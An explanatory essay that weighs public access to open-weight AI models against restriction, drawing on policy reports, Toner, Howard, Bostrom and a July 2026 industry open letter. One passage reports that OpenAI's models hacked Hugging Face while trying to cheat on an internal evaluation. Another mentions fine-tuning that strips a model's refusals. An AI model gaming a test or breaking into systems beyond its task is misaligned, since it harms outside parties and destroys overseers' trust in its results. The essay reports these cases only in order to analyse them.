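# Public access to dangerous technologies: should citizens be able to study and adapt advanced AI systems?

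## What public access to an advanced AI system means

Public access to a dangerous technology means that people outside the organisation that makes it can use, inspect, repair or change it. In artificial intelligence, the dispute is about general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write, translate, program computers and answer questions in most fields. Some people hold that citizens should be able to study and modify them even though they can help someone do serious harm. Others want the most capable models restricted, because misuse could be catastrophic and nobody can take a model back once the public has copies. "Access" can mean anything from typing a question into a website to rebuilding the model from its training data and code, so a good argument for one kind of access may not support another.

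### What a model consists of

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by calculating with a large set of numbers called weights. Someone who estimates the price of a flat from its floor area and its distance from the city centre uses two weights: how much each square metre adds and how much each kilometre takes off. A language model has billions. A computer sets these during training by running through an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can run the model.

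Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of training a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes songs in his style. Fine-tuning usually takes much less knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

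A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Some are built into the model, as when a chatbot declines to write a scam email because it was trained to refuse. Others operate outside it, as when the company closes the account of a customer who keeps asking for such emails. "Dual-use" describes anything that can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find security holes in software can help people fix those holes or break in through them.

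### From using a model to rebuilding it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, sorts models into seven grades by how much access outsiders have. The grades range from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download and use without restriction. They do not include supervised inspection, which comes from auditing. Adding it and dropping the finer distinctions leaves four levels of access.

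| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Usual name for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Using a service | Send requests through a website or a programming interface, and sometimes order fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Closed |
| Supervised inspection | Examine the model's internal calculations with controlled tools, without taking a copy | Closed |
| Holding the weights | Download the model, run it, modify it and pass it on | Open-weight |
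| Holding the weights, the code and the training data (or a full account of the data) | Study how the model came about and build it again | Open-source |

If doctors notice that their hospital's AI assistant is recommending full doses for patients with failing kidneys, the cause could lie in several places. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a similar case at a fictional financial firm, whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Most of the possible causes in that case apply here too: a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, an instruction hidden in its input, an update by the model's provider, or bad examples in the fine-tuning data. The hospital assistant's original training data may also simply have contained too little about kidneys.

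As the customer of a closed service, the hospital can still investigate some failures, since it may well keep its own logs, standing instructions to the model and reference documents. It can rerun the cases that went wrong, and if the cause is an outdated dosing table in those documents, it can replace the table. But it cannot inspect the model itself, and it may not even be able to repeat its own tests, because a provider can change the model without telling anyone. A failure may then disappear without the hospital ever learning why. Some providers let customers fine-tune their models, but OpenAI's version, as Nobel and colleagues point out, requires the data to be on OpenAI's servers, which for a hospital could mean sending out patient records.

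Supervised inspection allows a deeper look at the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which outside evaluators use an interface to read a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while handling an input), while the weights stay with the developer. Expiring accounts, records of every operation and on-site reading rooms reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor acting for the hospital could try to find out whether the line about kidney failure is represented in the activations but doesn't affect the answer, or isn't represented at all. Fixing the problem would still be up to the developer.

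Few outsiders can get even the diagnosis. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to the internals of leading models as highly limited, with developers free to decide who gets any. Time is short too: according to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The labels in this literature are treacherous. For Charnock and colleagues, "grey-box" access includes some of the model's internals, while for Dehghantanha and Homayoun it means the logs and documents around the model, with the internals out of reach.)

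With the weights on its own computers, the hospital can freeze one version, rerun the cases the model got wrong as often as it likes and fine-tune it on corrected ones, without any patient record leaving the building. After fine-tuning, it has to test everything again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A model fine-tuned on kidney cases may also become more likely to answer requests it used to refuse. The largest open-weight models also need hardware and expertise that a hospital may well lack.

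Only the training data would let anyone search for the bad dosing advice, remove it and retrain the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so no hospital will train one from scratch, but it might not have to. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release that includes the data mixtures, the training code and saved copies of the model from every major stage of training. A repairer could in principle return to the stage where the fault entered and repeat the training from there. Fully open models are somewhat less capable. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents one with 32 billion weights, the best of its size by its makers' tests. On several measures it scores a few points below the top open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones.

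### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, considers an AI system open source only if users are free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. So that users can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition. Nobel and colleagues note that the licence of Llama 3.2 excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids a list of uses, and that Meta has not disclosed the training data.

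In its questions and answers on the *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative allows developers to withhold data they cannot legally share, provided they describe it. For medical records, the description must be detailed enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Some critics think anything less than the full data undermines reproducibility. The Initiative replies that requiring full data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, which is probably true of medicine. Still, a hospital with only the description could build a similar assistant but could not search the original records for the entry that misled this one.

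### What changes once the weights are public

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where a model's weights become public. Until then, a developer can update filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down, but none of these measures works on copies that people have already downloaded. Zhang characterises models with public weights by five properties taken from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

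Broader access is the simplest of the five, and it tends to extend beyond what the licence allows. A developer can limit who may have the weights, but Kapoor and colleagues cite the case of Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, to show how hard such limits are to enforce. The second is customisation. Holders of the weights can fine-tune the model, including to remove its refusals, and they can store the weights less precisely or prune some so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. The third is local use. The model runs on the user's own hardware and the data stays there, which matters most in fields such as healthcare and finance.

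The fourth property is that nobody can recall the model. Hugging Face, a website from which people download models, can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but copies elsewhere will remain. The company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as NTIA observes, is designed so that no one party can control it. The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as the operator of a closed model can. It can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

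Last, the developer cannot monitor use, although this is more a matter of degree than the other four. No one but the user can see how a small model on a laptop is being used. But some companies rent out open-weight models on their own servers, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them to watch for abuse. Very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where another company often hosts them.

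It is hard to keep the benefits of public access without the harms. Because people can run the system on their own computers, a hospital can keep its records in-house, but the developer cannot see when a fraudster is using the system. Evidence is needed to determine the marginal risk, which is the danger this adds to what existing tools already allow.

### Repair, adaptation and scrutiny

The terms "repair", "adaptation" and "scrutiny" come from machines and ordinary software, and their meanings change somewhat when applied to AI models. A programmer repairs a program by finding the faulty line of source code and rewriting it. If a model makes a mistake about kidneys, however, nobody wrote that mistake, and nobody can point to the number in the model's weights that holds it. Repairing a model therefore means making it stop committing an error, by any method. Adapting it means fitting it to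 work its developer did not have in mind. Scrutinizing it means finding out what it does and why, which includes checking what the developer says about it.

Access to a model's weights alone is most useful for adaptation. Outsiders can fine-tune a model for a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Nobel and colleagues call this tinkering, and the term is reasonable because weights alone do not let anyone change the architecture, the basic layout of the calculation. A developer might want to change it so that a model can follow a patient's history over time. Anyone who has modified a model must also repeat the work when a better base model appears. But tinkering may be enough for a hospital that only wants to fix one fault in an assistant.

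Repair is less reliable, because fine-tuning may suppress the wrong doses without changing whatever produced them, and a related error can then appear in a case that nobody thought to test. Nobel and colleagues compare a trained model to a cake, from which no one can reliably work out the ingredients and how it was baked. They give the example of a model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, though outsiders without the data can only make an educated guess.

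Researchers can use a model's weights to study its internals, attack it with the tools a criminal would use and repeat one another's experiments on a version that no company can retire. The weights do not reveal whether a test's questions were already in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect little more than memorization. *Instella* (2025) lists this contamination among the problems that are hard to audit when the data is undisclosed. A hospital choosing an assistant by its score on a medical exam would want to know about it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers also need to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it amplifies a prejudice or merely repeats it. They add that open weights make outside evaluation possible but do not guarantee that anyone does it.

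### Freedom and entitlement

People who claim a right to use or modify AI may mean a freedom or an entitlement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a claim-right always corresponds to a duty in someone else, which may be only a duty to refrain from doing something. A freedom to use or modify AI, in this sense, obliges the state not to forbid it, while an entitlement obliges somebody to provide access.

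The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) creates a freedom to use computational resources, which it defines to include machine learning, for private, lawful purposes. State and local authorities may restrict that use only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act does not change federal law or trade secret protections, and it does not require anyone to supply a model. A Montana hospital therefore has some protection if it runs a model it obtained lawfully, but its vendor may still refuse to provide the weights.

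*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that access to AI should be an entitlement. It raises the concern that AI companies, under pressure from energy demand, will cut back citizens' free access, and it holds that the market alone should not decide who gets AI's output. A government could fully honour this right without any model's weights being released, because people can get output through a service. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes further by distinguishing a privilege to use a technology from a power to reshape it. However, it gives that power to communities, through means such as local assemblies and public audits, and barely discusses individuals who download a model and use it at home.

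At every level of access, a person can have one kind of claim without the other. A freedom to modify weights is of little use if no developer publishes any, and an entitlement to use a chatbot doesn't help someone who wants to change it. The hospital that wants its vendor to open up the faulty assistant is asking for an entitlement. Supervised inspection might satisfy it, if the vendor also had a duty to fix what the auditor finds. A programmer who wants to keep running a model already on a home computer is asking only for a freedom, but that freedom must include holding the weights.

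## The arguments for access

Supporters of wider access to AI cite concerns about repair, adaptation, scrutiny, power, defence and resilience. A better contract with the vendor would address some of these concerns, and a supervised inspector would address others, but supporters often combine them as if only publishing a model's weights would address them all.

### Repair and ownership

The oldest argument is based on property rights. People may do what they like with a device they own as long as they harm nobody. Opening, fixing or changing it usually harms nobody, so owners should not need the manufacturer's permission. The computer scientist Edward Felten, in *The New Freedom to Tinker Movement* (2013), calls this the freedom to "understand, discuss, repair, and modify" the devices one owns. He sees it as threatened by a "permission culture" in which the law punishes people for acting without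 authorisation even when they have damaged nothing. At the time, for example, Americans were fighting for the right to unlock their own phones.

In *Freedom to Tinker* (2016), the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson divides this freedom into eight parts, from imagining what one might do with an object to sharing what one has made from it. American trade secret law already protects some of this. A firm may buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns. Samuelson explains that the law can allow this because the work is slow and costly enough to preserve the original maker's head start. That reasoning gives little support to forcing a developer to hand over its weights, which a rival could copy in an afternoon.

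Chowdhury (2024), in *Your right to repair AI systems*, applies the idea to AI. She starts with farmers who fought for the right to repair their own AI-powered tractors, and proposes that everyone should be able to report faults in AI systems, patch them and even retrain them. The tractor suits her argument because the farmer owns it, along with a copy of any model that runs on board. The hospital with the faulty assistant has only a subscription, so an argument from property gives it almost no support. It would have to argue instead that the vendor has a duty to fix faults.

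Felten and Samuelson both accept that tinkering can do harm. Samuelson mentions software changes that fix one problem and cause a bigger one, as well as people who break into computers on purpose. Both want the law to punish the harmful acts and leave other tinkerers alone. This approach works for phones, because a badly modified phone hurts few people and a court can punish the person responsible. It would work much less well for an act that could kill thousands, since no punishment would make up for the deaths.

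The last of Samuelson's eight parts, a right to pass on the results, causes a further difficulty. A farmer can share a tractor repair as a set of instructions, but sharing a modified model often means sharing the whole model. A right to pass on the results is therefore close to a right to release the model publicly, although owners could still have a right to repair their own copies without anything becoming public.

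### Adaptation

Developers cannot foresee everything people will need, and people with an unusual need tend to understand it best. Meeting that need may require changing the model. On this argument, users should be able to change models without first persuading the developer that their idea is good.

Samuelson cites research showing that users have improved sports equipment, craft tools and household goods for themselves. She borrows a comparison with marshes from Andrew Torrance and Eric von Hippel, who study this kind of invention. People used to regard marshes as wasteland or a source of disease, and only later understood how much lived in them. Badly designed rules could likewise destroy amateur invention before anyone knew what it would have produced.

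*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, counts over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show that people experiment a great deal, but not how many of the modified models work well or are used. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, gives the single example of the actor and director Ben Affleck, who used open-weight models with his own dataset on a recent film. The *International AI Safety Report* describes open weights as critical for poorer regions, because communities there may otherwise have no part in developing AI.

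Users can already do a lot of adaptation without the weights, by giving a closed service instructions, reference documents and fine-tuning data. This doesn't work for people who cannot send their data out, who lack a reliable connection or whose purpose the provider forbids. A developer could license the weights to some of them, as software companies license other valuable code, but they would have to apply and a reviewer would have to judge their applications. The best reason for making adaptable models public comes from the research on user innovation, which suggests that good ideas often come from people no reviewer would have picked.

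The benefit of letting people adapt models is a weaker reason for publishing the most capable ones. A model for medical note-taking or a minority language need not be able to find security holes in a power grid. The AI Frontiers commentary argues for openness even with the most advanced models, on the grounds that useful applications will depend on them. But where an older open model can do the job, people adapting it lose little by waiting for newer ones.

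### Scrutiny

Engineers overlook mistakes in their own work, and a company may have reasons not to look for some of them. If outsiders with other skills and interests can examine the system, they will find a few of these mistakes, and somebody can then correct them. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) cites medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and expose errors.

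The faults outsiders can find in a model depend on how much access they have. Anyone with an account can discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. The AI Frontiers commentary lists subtler faults that a buyer would want to rule out, such as a model's tendency to repeat foreign propaganda or insert security holes into the code it writes. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can also check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Some research on the inner workings of models requires direct access to the weights.

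*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or interprets their internals. It also describes a way to study a model's internals without having a copy of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar facility in Europe let researchers read the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free. A developer could in principle use the same kind of system to offer supervised inspection of a closed model, if it were willing or the law required it.

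People need more than a model's weights to establish how it was made. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose entire training run outsiders can audit. According to its makers, even an open-source release cannot prove that the published data and code produced the published weights. Such proof requires training calculations that give exactly the same result when repeated. Few people who want to know whether a chatbot is safe need this level of proof, but a court investigating how a fault arose might.

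The argument is weakest on correcting flaws. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so a flaw that researchers publish may help attackers for as long as those copies circulate. Supervised inspection of a closed model seems like the better option here, provided that the developer does not choose the inspectors and cannot stop them from publishing.

### Power

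*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of harm, so the only way to rule out misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and give them a narrow, controlled service. But those who hold the full model can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, only groups rich enough to train it or ruthless enough to steal it will have it, and they could become stronger than any state. Howard thinks gaps in power on this scale have historically led to violence and subjugation.

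Howard concludes that governments should regulate how people use models, not how they build them. People who cause harm would be liable for it, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and governments would directly protect places such as chemical laboratories. He concedes that some people would use open models to hurt others, and that licensing would do only limited damage if AI stops improving. His argument concerns a future in which AI becomes enormously powerful, the same future that frightens people who want restrictions.

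Events have weakened two of Howard's premises. One is that models cannot cause harm until someone uses them, so developing a model cannot be harmful. But Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. The other premise is that society has time. Howard cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, and AI has since advanced far faster than that implied. This makes his concern about the concentration of power more urgent, but it also leaves the rest of society less time to learn to handle open models.

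Publishing weights would also do less for equality than Howard's essay suggests. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, cites an argument by Liesenfeld and colleagues that even the most open releases fail to democratise research, because the work still takes the computing power of a data centre. Publication ends a company's monopoly on its model, but a company with 100,000 chips can still run far more copies of it than a citizen with one chip.

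In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) is concerned with independence more than equality. He imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her requests, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. She may not be able to sign up at all, because providers generally require a credit card from a bank they trust. With a model on her own laptop, she avoids both problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of campaigners. He has seen activists use AI to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways of communicating when the internet goes down.

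Most of his evidence is his own experience, and he admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. Police can seize a laptop, and a government that spies on its citizens can download the same model. Even so, it is hard to think of an alternative to a downloadable model for the dissident, who needs a system that no company or state can monitor or withdraw. It must be able to draft plans and write software, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world.

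Konwinski seeks a middle position. He takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects unconditional openness, but he objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the most advanced systems. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy in 2026 after researchers protested, but Konwinski is bothered most that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, its own large computers and access to leading models. This would let independent researchers work on the most advanced systems, though it would not do much for the dissident.

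### Defence

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website, technology companies argue that criminals and hostile states will use capable AI whatever the law says, and that defenders will lose to them without models of comparable ability. They add that open models let many teams look for security holes and repair them.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent from ordinary software. These programs bombard other software with unusual inputs until something breaks. They find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Fuzzers became standard tools of defence, partly because defenders can get deeper into their own systems than attackers can.

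But people had to run the fuzzers and fix the bugs they found. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies among the places with poor defences today. A hospital without security staff gains little from the right to download a model, and an attacker needs to find only one such hospital. According to Forlini, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

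Defenders can also get what they need without publication. They need a capable model that will do security work, much of which looks like an attack, and that they can safely use on confidential systems. A developer could offer vetted organisations a version that refuses less, a form of trusted access. But it is hard to provide this access quickly and to everyone who needs it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* (2026), even Hugging Face, a well-known company, turned to a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack because Anthropic's safeguards could not distinguish its defence from an attack. A small water company with no contacts at an AI developer would probably have more difficulty getting access.

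### Resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner shares most of the concerns of those who support restriction. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, that someone will probably try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

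Her reason is that the cost of matching any fixed level of AI performance falls quickly, even though the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train. A laptop with a good gaming chip can often do a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon is a fixed level of performance, so it will get cheaper too. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

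Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to stockpile protective equipment. She also wants to lengthen this period, so she supports keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She agrees with people who want the weights now that access should not be restricted permanently, but she recommends delaying it.

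Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more favourable to open models. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and they think a variety of models adds to it. When many applications rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. If restriction is the main defence, one theft of model weights can defeat it. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count confident predictions of AI catastrophe among these. Yet they admit that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, unlike most of the other measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems. They advise governments to promote open releases cautiously and to be ready to change course.

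The arguments for access depend heavily on how fast AI improves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop and become far more capable than they allow for. Toner concedes that she does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to those.

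Even without a self-improvement loop, the buffer may be too short. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They use this to argue against restriction, which may help in the short run but would need licences and controls on research to enforce strictly, all for a small delay. The short gap also makes adaptation harder. Nobody builds a vaccine plant or replaces a power company's computers in three months, so the work would have to start before the dangerous capability exists, which is why Toner also wants better forecasting. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little of this work so far. If a country allows open releases because it expects society to adapt, and society doesn't, neither restriction nor adaptation will protect it.

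### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free download that rivalled the best American models. On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to the government to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* (2026). An open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed two days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded the letter and interprets it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights. Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune* that the letter never mentions China.

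The original version, on Nvidia's website, has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270, with Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX among them. Anthropic is not on the list.

Most of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition then lowers prices for models, chips and cloud services. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They argue that openness helps security because outsiders can examine open models, whereas closed ones can fail without anyone outside noticing, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories ask the government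 to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also want it to treat distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The letter nevertheless opposes prohibition and argues that protections should address demonstrated harms. That rule is sensible for fraud, where a government can observe the first cases and then act, but poor for an engineered disease, where the first case could be the catastrophe. The letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological weapons, and it does not name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish.

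Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could eventually become its main customers. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, but Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Not signing also fits Anthropic's interests, since it sells access to closed models.

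None of this makes the arguments wrong, but it does make the 270 signatures better evidence of commercial demand than of expert agreement about risk. The letter also commits its signatories to very little. They ask for the freedom to publish weights, but none promises to publish its best model.

### How much access each argument needs

Supervised access works when the supervisor and the person seeking access want roughly the same thing. A developer may be glad to have an auditor find a fault, and it has good reason to help a hospital defend against an attack. The power argument is the hardest to satisfy with supervised access because it is an objection to the supervisor's power. A researcher who gets access only on the developer's terms still depends on the developer, or on the state if a state agency runs the scheme. Competing providers, a right of appeal or an independent body with its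 own copy of the weights would all help researchers and businesses, but Gladstein's dissident could not use any scheme in which her own government has a say.

Even the power argument does not always call for the newest model. An older one may be enough for the dissident. In Howard's version, an older model is not enough if those with the best model can use it to pull further ahead, because releasing last year's model to the public leaves the imbalance in place.

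| Argument | Lowest level of access that would satisfy it | Is public release necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and ownership | Holding the weights, for the owner of a machine that contains the model; using a service, for a subscriber whose vendor has a duty to fix faults | No, unless owners may also share modified models |
| Adaptation | Using a service that offers fine-tuning; holding the weights, where data must stay in-house or the provider forbids the purpose | Only to reach inventors whom nobody could pick out in advance, and older models may be enough for them |
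| Scrutiny | Supervised inspection; the training data and code too, for questions about how a fault arose | No, if inspectors are independent and free to publish |
| Power | Holding the weights | Yes: of an adequate model for the dissident, and of the leading models for Howard |
| Defence | Using a service that refuses less; holding the weights, where confidential data must stay in-house | No, if vetting is fast and reaches small organisations |
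| Resilience | Using a service, for the people who prepare defences | No, and Toner's version favours a delay |

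## The arguments for restriction

People who favour restriction worry about models capable enough to escape human control, disable vital services or help someone kill on a large scale. Most of them object to publishing such a model's weights but accept public use of it through a monitored service. Hardly anyone wants to keep all AI from the public. The arguments for restriction rest on different premises, so a rebuttal of one often doesn't apply to the others.

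### A technology that makes mass killing easy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

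An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and somebody would have used such a bomb. He calls it luck that atomic bombs are harder to make than that.

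His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Applied to public access, the argument goes like this:

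1. Some technology may let one person or a small group cause mass death with materials that anyone can get.
2. In a large population, a few people would want to do so, and no threat of punishment would stop them.
3. If everybody has the technology, those few people have it too.
4. Wide access to such a technology would therefore be fatal, however responsibly everyone else behaved.

Bostrom calls the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could the "apocalyptic residual". If they are one in a million, there are more than 8,000 of them worldwide. The more a single use of a technology destroys, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, but civilisation probably would not survive if the same five could make a germ that kills billions.

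It is much less certain whether any such technology is coming. Bostrom leaves the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the answer is no. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. The lack of data is a fair challenge to anyone who claims a trend, but Bostrom's argument requires only one such technology, which he calls a black ball, and it might appear without a trend leading up to it.

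The remedies are frightening too. Bostrom thinks general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors in real time. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule may radicalise people, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it was meant to stop. This is only a plausible suggestion, because his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

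Restrictions on AI models need not go nearly so far. For biotechnology, Bostrom himself suggests a narrower measure, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. A closed model works in much the same way, since people get its output while the company keeps the model. The fear of tyranny is a much weaker objection to a rule that binds a handful of developers. The objection becomes stronger if, as Toner expects, each dangerous capability eventually needs no more computing power than a laptop has, because enforcing the rule would then require monitoring people's laptops.

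### Releases that nobody can undo

Developers misjudge their models, and users find abilities and flaws that the developer missed. A developer can correct such a mistake in a service but not in published weights. Withholding weights is easier to reverse, since the developer can still publish them later. So when the possible harm is very large, publishing a model should require stronger evidence of safety than offering it as a service. However, delay harms people who need the model now, such as dissidents, and publishing it later does not undo that harm.

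Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who founded Creative Commons and spent years promoting free software, disagrees with many of his old allies about releasing AI models openly because he considers the risk of irreversible harm too serious. In a 2024 interview with Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away for free and may have no way to defuse. When people argue that openness made ordinary software safer, he replies that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear bombs.

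The comparison is a good reply to the claim that spreading a destructive power always neutralizes it. But it fits most AI models poorly because, unlike a bomb, they also do useful work such as translating letters and taking medical notes. Lessig accepts that open models may be the only way for the developing world to get AI, and he thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to pose a significant risk. He would worry less if chips could shut down dangerous models, users could not remove safeguards, and researchers knew better how to control AI.

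A common reply to the argument from irreversibility is that private weights may not stay private. A thief who copies them has them for good. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold a model's weights. For one of them, exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software, it estimated that an amateur had a less than 20% chance of success and the most capable state a more than 80% chance. It also defined five levels of security, from basic measures that stop only amateurs to isolated networks meant to stop the most capable attackers. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three. Reuters could not verify this.

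Theft is a bigger problem for restrictions aimed at hostile states than for those aimed at terrorists. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it from everyone else, whereas publication gives it to terrorists as well. However, a criminal or an angry employee might post stolen weights online, and the public would then have the model before anyone had prepared for its release. A government that relies on restriction therefore has to require much better security from developers.

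### Biology and the advantage of the attacker

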